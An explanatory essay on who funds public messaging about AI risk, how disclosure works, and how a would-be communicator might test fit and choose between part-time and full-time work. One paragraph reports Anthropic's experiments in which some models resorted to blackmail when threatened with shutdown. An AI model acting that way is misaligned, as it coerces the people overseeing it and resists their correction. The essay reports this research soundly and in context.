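The links are good evidence that creators worked with Urban Legend, which declined to comment, but much weaker evidence of who hired it. Only one post named a client, Build American AI. Most of Urban Legend's campaigns have nothing to do with AI, and some contradict one another, so the company seems willing to sell to almost anyone.

### The charge of a funded campaign

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, thinks donors' money has caused much of the public's worry about AI. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that Open Philanthropy paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence, he cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

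The polls are poor evidence that donors' spending has made Americans more afraid of AI. China and the United States differ in their press, their politics and their recent economic growth, and any of these could affect how people see AI. In YouGov's polls, American concern about AI ending humanity also fell between 2023 and early 2025. If donors' spending were causing the fear, one would expect it to have risen as they spent more on reaching the public.

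Other critics have tried to add up the money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has long criticised AI doom, published a funding map in October 2026 totalling about $2.9 billion. The Bull Moose Project says in a report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion.

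Two critics of the same movement have published totals $3 billion apart, so the total depends heavily on what they count. Coefficient Giving also pays for work on global health and farm animals, so a count of everything it has spent would include malaria prevention. The Bull Moose report also lists more than $611 million in political donations, but a donor who supports a Democrat may be thinking about abortion or taxes rather than AI. Even money strictly for AI safety pays for technical research, university posts and training as well as messages.

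The largest public-facing budgets mentioned so far add up to roughly $24 million, less than 1% of $2.9 billion. They are $8 million for Protect What's Human, $4.8 million for 80,000 Hours' marketing, $4.4 million for Rational Animations, MIRI's entire projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024, and $1.2 million for a year of the Digital Media Accelerator. The list is incomplete and covers different periods, but even if the real figure were ten times higher, it would be only about 8%.

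The critics' better argument is that donors can influence a debate by choosing who takes part in it, even without spending large sums. Tani recalls a 2023 Politico report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", was paying for fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices. Such a fellow costs far less than a television campaign and may have more influence on a bill. The fellow's views may be sincere, but a foundation still helped put someone with those views in a senator's office.

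Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 gave Sacks a new example. Amuse on X, which defends Sacks, points out that *The Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's own post. Kokotajlo, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Encode AI's general counsel shared the post within 15 minutes. Tallinn's fund gives money to both Encode and Kokotajlo's organisation.

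Sacks is right that Coxon had help. Huxiu reports that Coxon told CNN friends had worked on the post's wording with him in a shared document, and that he had asked people in advance to repost it. Most people planning to resign publicly would do something similar, and it doesn't show that a donor arranged the post. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

Sacks's opponents make the same kind of argument about his side. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets that attacked AI safety advocates and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House or the AI industry, including Leading the Future, Andreessen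 Horowitz and Innovation Council Action, a political group linked to Sacks.

Johnston has an interest too. He was writing for Model Republic, a publication of The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies and would probably gain from discrediting their defenders. He does admit that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and that some loud critics have no known connection to the industry. A more serious problem is that he found the accounts by searching for the attacks, which can show who was loudest but not that anyone told them what to write. A post with 173 million views will make a lot of people angry on the same day without any coordination. The fast reposts that made Sacks suspicious don't prove coordination either.

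Some accusations about funding are even weaker. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes wealthy technology investors who believe that China pays local activists to oppose American data centres, a theory that has spread quickly despite a lack of evidence. Residents have reasons to object without being paid, such as noise or the fear of higher electricity bills.

### Reporters paid through Tarbell

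Funding matters differently for journalists, because their readers expect them not to take sides. In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. The reporter was a fellow paid by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations in the story. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then added a note about the connection.

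Tarbell says it keeps its funding strictly separate from what its fellows write, and that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Coefficient Giving, which also funds Tarbell, said it was not involved in decisions about coverage. OpenAI declined to comment on its complaint.

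The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accuses Tarbell of paying for journalism that treats a promising technology as a "slow-motion apocalypse". Tani found more variety in the fellows' work, which included newsworthy scoops, some favourable to AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about taking reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view, because trust in the media was already very low. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of their work. A media ethics expert he asked for an opinion had to decline because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

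The firewall probably keeps donors from ordering or blocking a story, but it can't do much about which topics and reporters get funded. Tarbell pays for reporting on AI, not on hospitals, and it once invited people who wanted to reduce AI risk to apply. A newsroom that gets a free reporter to cover AI will publish more about AI, and some of it will be bad news for AI companies. But OpenAI objected to who had paid for the NBC story and, as far as Tani reports, didn't dispute the facts. A reader who wants to know whether the threats happened can ask the nonprofits that received them.

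OpenAI also supports journalism. OpenAI (2026) announced tools, training and partnerships for students and newsrooms, starting with two American journalism schools. The company also helped create a fellowship to support newsrooms' use of AI (The Lenfest Institute, *Five news organizations to join Lenfest Institute AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*). One project, at ProPublica, was a system for sorting tips from readers. Building such a tool creates less of a conflict than writing about OpenAI would, but a newsroom could still become reluctant to offend a company that supplies its money or software.

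OpenAI has a much closer relationship with TBPN, a daily technology talk show it bought. The Decoder reports that OpenAI promised the show editorial independence, but that the show will be used for marketing and report to the company's head of communications. Tarbell's fellows, by contrast, at least have an editor who doesn't work for the funder. TBPN's hosts never claimed to do investigative reporting, and TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN* quotes one of them: "We were never in the scoop industry."

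### What audiences can find out

American disclosure rules often don't cover this kind of message. The Federal Trade Commission expects creators to disclose clearly when someone has paid them to recommend a product, but a video about beating China isn't selling one. If the video doesn't mention a candidate, the rules for election advertising usually don't cover it either. Super PACs have to report their donors, but nonprofits such as Build American AI generally don't, which is why critics call such groups "dark money".

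In practice, audiences learn very different amounts.

| | Can the audience see that someone paid? | Can they see who? |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News story, after OpenAI's complaint | Yes | Yes |
| Build American AI's first lifestyle posts | Sometimes | Not always |
| AI posts linked to Urban Legend | Hardly ever | One named Build American AI |

An "ad" label alone is of limited use on a political message because it doesn't name the payer. Viewers can guess that a creator recommending a face cream was paid by the manufacturer. But if she says America must win the AI race, the payer could be a chip company, a politician or a worried billionaire, and each would give viewers reason to question a different part of the message.

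A full disclosure can be short. In *AI Journalist*, Bye tells readers of her website that Open Philanthropy partly funds the Tarbell Fellowship and Transformer, and that neither Open Philanthropy nor Tarbell has editorial control over her writing. She adds that her partner works at Google DeepMind. A critic could use either fact against her, and readers can decide for themselves how much it matters. Creators of sponsored videos could likewise name the original funder at the start and say who wrote the script.

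### Checking the claim itself

People who know who paid for a message know where to look for a problem. The AI Policy Institute, whose poll found overwhelming support for an off switch, depends partly on money from Tallinn, a donor who worries about AI, so it makes sense to check the wording of the question and look for similar polls by other organizations. Quinnipiac University's poll found equally broad support for independent safety standards. The questions are different, but a poll can evidently find a large majority for regulation without Tallinn's money.

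A funded message can also mislead without containing a false statement. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Huxiu reports, two of the 16 models tested, including one of Anthropic's own, resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs when they faced a shutdown. The researchers had deliberately closed off almost every legitimate alternative. In control runs with no threat of shutdown and no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and Anthropic said it had never seen such behaviour in real use. Someone paid to frighten or reassure people could accurately quote only the result that suits their purpose. Readers can catch the omission by checking how Anthropic set up the test.

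## Who should do this work, and when should it stay a side activity?

Almost anyone who understands AI risk can explain it to a friend without first asking whether they have a talent for it. Personal fit matters more for someone considering spending years on this work or leaving a job they already do well.

### Signs of fit

80,000 Hours looks first for people who find it fairly easy to produce work in some medium. It adds that almost everyone finds writing difficult, so someone who can write for a few hours a day and finish things is doing well. Other people should also tend to find their work clear. A good candidate probably already spends a lot of time with the medium, like a would-be writer who reads blogs all day. Social skills help, although 80,000 Hours thinks a nerdy and awkward person can make an amazing blogger.

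None of these signs shows whether someone is right about AI. Someone who misunderstands the subject will spread more mistakes if they are fluent and prolific than if they are slow. 80,000 Hours says communicators may need especially good judgement about which ideas to spread. That judgement is harder to test than fluency, but one rough test is to have two knowledgeable reviewers read a draft and see which errors they both find.

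The charity also suggests what might count as promising after two to four years.

| Medium | Promising level |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Often 100,000 views per video |
| TikTok | Often 100,000 likes per video |
| Podcast | Over 1,000 subscribers, and 3,000 downloads of a typical episode |
| Newsletter | Over 5,000 subscribers |
| Twitter | 10,000 followers |
| Established press | Work in more than two major publications |

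These levels are guesses, and 80,000 Hours doesn't report what happened to people who reached or missed them. The TikTok level is probably much harder to reach than the YouTube one, because far fewer people like a video than watch it.

By these standards, at least one useful project looks like a disappointment. Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research, in April 2018. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2019) reports 889 subscribers after a year, and *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2021) reports 2,443 after three, less than half the suggested level. But Shah was writing for technical safety researchers, and he estimated in 2019 that they and the field's strategy and policy researchers would account for only 100 to 200 subscribers. There weren't 5,000 such readers to reach. Missing one of these levels is a worse sign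 for someone whose plan depends on mass outreach.

80,000 Hours recommends becoming a public intellectual only sometimes, partly because of the risk of accidental harm. In its review of public communication, it says this path is probably even harder than becoming a successful academic, because it often takes some academic success as well as excellent communication skills and a lot of time building a public profile. The charity describes the review as a shallow investigation, so its recommendation is little more than a considered opinion.

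This seems to conflict with Benjamin Todd's claim that communications is a huge bottleneck, but Todd was talking partly about press and media work for organisations. An employer may struggle to find one good writer while thousands of people compete to become YouTubers, the career Gen Z wanted most in one poll.

### Communication skills or subject knowledge first?

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell, advises people to build an aptitude instead of aiming for a particular role. Under his advice, someone who wants to be a communicator would pick an audience they understand better than most people in the field do, then take any job that involves communicating with that audience and getting regular feedback. The job doesn't have to be about AI. He thinks people can get a fairly good idea of how they are doing within two or three years, mostly from how well they do by the ordinary standards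 of journalism, public relations or whatever they chose.

With this approach, people don't have to wait for one of the few jobs in AI risk to open up, and the skill remains useful if none ever does. The drawback is that they could spend three years writing well about subjects other than AI risk.

Probably Good takes nearly the opposite view and advises learning the subject first. It also puts more weight on the choice of employer, because communications staff multiply the effect of an organisation's other work. Better publicity is useless if that work is useless, and a talented press officer makes things worse if the organisation is promoting a bad policy.

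The right advice depends largely on what someone already knows. A machine learning engineer who has never written for outsiders mostly needs practice with an audience, while an experienced reporter who has never read a safety evaluation needs to learn the subject.

### Part-time or full-time?

The most obvious reason to go full time is to get more practice. Someone who spends five hours a week on communication gets about 250 hours of practice a year, compared with around 1,900 in a full-time job. Some formats are hardly possible at that pace. 80,000 Hours spent about 450 staff hours on its first long video, which would take one person 90 weeks at five hours a week. The charity generally recommends that people who want communication to be their core skill eventually make it their main focus.

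A newsletter is much easier to combine with a job, especially if the job involves reading the same material. Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on his in the first year, but he would have spent about half of that reading and summarising papers anyway, so the newsletter added 300 to 400 hours, or six to eight a week. Someone whose job has nothing to do with AI would have to find all 15 hours that each issue took.

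An hour of part-time work may also achieve more than an hour of full-time work. Karnofsky guesses that someone well suited to independent research could reach the same early milestones in one full-time year or in two to three years at a day a week. The part-time schedule adds up to only about half a year of work, which he thinks could be enough because people keep thinking about their ideas between sessions. This could also apply to writing essays, though probably less to video editing.

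At first, a side activity is much better for income. Creators who live from their work often have to make what sells, and 80,000 Hours suggests that people who establish themselves in a competitive field might then give perhaps 20% of their time to projects they consider socially valuable. An engineer who writes one day a week can give the same share immediately, though they will reach a much smaller audience. For a short trial of full-time work, 80,000 Hours says someone could ask the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund for $10,000 to make YouTube videos for three months. At 40 hours a week, that is just about enough time for one video as elaborate as 80,000 Hours' own, so a grantee should probably make several simpler ones.

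A main job can also give someone credibility, and 80,000 Hours thinks academia is unusually good for this because it requires expertise and a lot of writing. Shah found that his newsletter gave him credibility in turn. It became what he was best known for, and he thought it showed AI researchers that he wasn't a random outsider criticising them. Someone who leaves a technical job keeps the credential, but their knowledge of how current systems work will go out of date unless they keep it up.

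Freedom to speak doesn't clearly favour either choice. Employers can restrict what staff say, while full-time creators may worry about upsetting funders. After Shah joined DeepMind, his newsletter carried a notice that it represented his views and not his employer's. But even before that, he left strong criticism of particular papers out of the public version. He didn't want to alienate anyone, and he expected that talking to the researchers would improve his opinion of their work about 90% of the time. An independent writer without colleagues in the field could be blunter but, if Shah's estimate is roughly right, would also be wrong more often.

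The last consideration, what the person would otherwise do, probably matters most. In the comments on *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, a reader suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job. Shah replied that it would then be about twice as long, and that he didn't expect people to read most of it. He suspected that a full-time researcher like him would do more good by spending the extra time on research than by summarising everything. Many people in his field already used the newsletter he produced in 15 hours a week, and another 25 hours would mainly have made it longer. Someone whose job does nothing to reduce AI risk would give up much less work that helps the cause, so full-time communication can make sense for them with a smaller expected audience.

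### If advanced AI arrives soon

Someone who starts building an audience at the end of 2026 and takes two to four years to reach the levels that 80,000 Hours calls promising will get there between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. Todd told Qureshi that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that AI research and development is automated by the end of 2028. Todd thinks automation could then produce about five years of AI progress in one. If Clark is right, a new creator is more likely than not to face that acceleration before having much of an audience.

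This is a reason to reach an existing audience instead of building one. A person can write for an organisation that legislators already listen to, appear on someone else's podcast or help an established creator check a script. Todd says people can move into communications and similar roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He wants more people to make such moves, so his estimate may be optimistic.

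But automated AI research wouldn't necessarily end the need for explanation. The public and Congress paid the most attention to AI risk after the Hugging Face breach and the warnings that followed, and they would presumably want explanations even more during a sudden acceleration. A creator whose audience trusts them in 2029 could be very useful if governments still had decisions to make. By Clark's own figures, there is also a 40% chance that automation takes longer.

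Todd considers several scenarios, from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and doesn't think everyone should plan for the fastest. He points out that a senior government official has far more influence now than a new graduate. The official should probably use that influence soon, while the graduate has little yet and may have decades of work ahead, so practice is a better use of their time. Like the official, a cookery writer with 50,000 loyal readers already has influence, so if they are worried about AI, they have more reason to mention it this year than to spend three years becoming an expert.

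### When another kind of work would do more good

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research career review* argues that technical solutions could prevent AI systems from behaving dangerously, and that people able to find them are scarce. Someone who could do that research well should need strong evidence of an unusual gift for communication before giving it up, because explaining a problem doesn't solve it. The argument for policy work is similar, since somebody has to draft a law that works even when a worried public demands one. Todd sees a huge need for people in policy and government too.

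People who don't want to change jobs can donate instead. Todd argues for donating with the example of METR, which had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two per quarter. At that rate, the list would take roughly four to eight years to finish. But if staff are the limit, money will help only if METR can find more people to hire, so a qualified engineer might help more by applying.

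### People who stopped

There is little testimony from people who tried this work and left it. Shah's newsletter is the closest case, but he left no clear account of why it ended. He had recruited other writers, but after three years more than half of them no longer wrote summaries. He later apologised for a long hiatus, saying he had been really busy. The latest listed episode of *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, which Robert Miles recorded, is from July 2022.

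A communicator may do this work for years without finding out whether it helps. In 2019 Shah thought his newsletter was probably worth the time, with a non-negligible chance that it wasn't, and two years later he was no more certain. Part of the difficulty was that, with hundreds of subscribers, he received a comment on the content only about once every three or four weeks.

Dylan Matthews left journalism, though not necessarily because it disappointed him. Roush (2025), in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*, reports that he had spent 12 years at the news site Vox, where he hosted a podcast. That December he became a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, working on economic growth instead of AI risk. His move shows at least that experience as a communicator can lead to other work.

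*Changing the world for the worse* expresses more regret. Its writer had helped AI safety grow, and quit a job in effective altruism in the month that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. By then, it seemed to the writer that investment in AI safety had mainly accelerated AI. But this regret is about having enlarged the field, which involves much more than communication.

Other people never get a job in AI safety. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes professionals, some with many years in communications, who spent months learning, networking and volunteering before they gave up and moved to other sectors. The account is second-hand and doesn't show how common this is. People who give up seldom publish essays about it, so published advice comes disproportionately from those who succeeded.

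### An engineer's choice

Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 a year at a payments company and wants to explain AI risk. She could write for five hours a week, take eight weeks of unpaid leave for a fellowship, or resign.

| | Five hours a week | Eight-week fellowship | Leaving the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the first year | 250 | 320 | 1,920 |
| Pay lost, before any grant or stipend | None | About $23,000 | $150,000 |
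| What she could learn | Whether she finishes things and people read them | Whether she improves with mentors and whole days to work | Whether she can attract an audience or funding |
| If it goes badly | She stops | She returns to her job | She looks for a new job |

The fellowship would give her more practice in two months than she would get in a year of evenings. But she might not get in, because these programmes reject most applicants and she doesn't yet have much to show them. If she resigned now, she would risk a year's salary before knowing whether she can finish six articles.

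80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends testing a career in steps that take progressively more time. A person spends 2–5 hours reading about the work, 2–20 hours talking to people who do it, and one to four weeks on a short project before committing to anything that takes months. The first two steps would take the engineer at most five weeks of evenings. She should try to talk to at least one person who has left the work, since that is the experience she is least likely to read about.

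For her project, she could spend 12 weeks writing six short articles, at ten hours each, for software engineers, an audience she knows well. She might show the first two only to colleagues, as Shah did when he shared his newsletter only with his research group for almost two months before making it public. He also promised himself to continue for at least six months as long as most other people thought it was valuable, and later renewed the commitment three months at a time. A similar promise would stop her from quitting after one bad week and give her a date to reconsider.

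It would be a good sign if she finished all six without anyone reminding her, if a knowledgeable reviewer found fewer mistakes in the last article than in the first, and if strangers started asking her questions. A small audience or a lack of comments after three months means very little, given how few comments Shah received. She should be more worried by a folder of unfinished drafts, or by a reviewer who keeps correcting the same misunderstanding. If she notices she is making each article more frightening because the frightening ones get read, she should reconsider why she is writing them.

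How soon she expects advanced AI affects the order of the tests more than it affects the tests themselves. If she finds Clark's estimate convincing, she should apply for the fellowship and for in-house jobs while she is still writing the articles. If she expects progress to take decades, she loses little by spending a year of evenings on the articles first. She probably isn't sure, and an application takes only a few hours, so she may as well apply either way.

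Leaving her job becomes reasonable once she has both a project that clearly won't fit into five hours a week, such as an investigation or a series of films, and either an offer or about a year of funding. Wanting to write longer articles isn't enough. If she dislikes the work, a tenth of her salary would pay for someone else's three-month trial on YouTube, with $5,000 left over.
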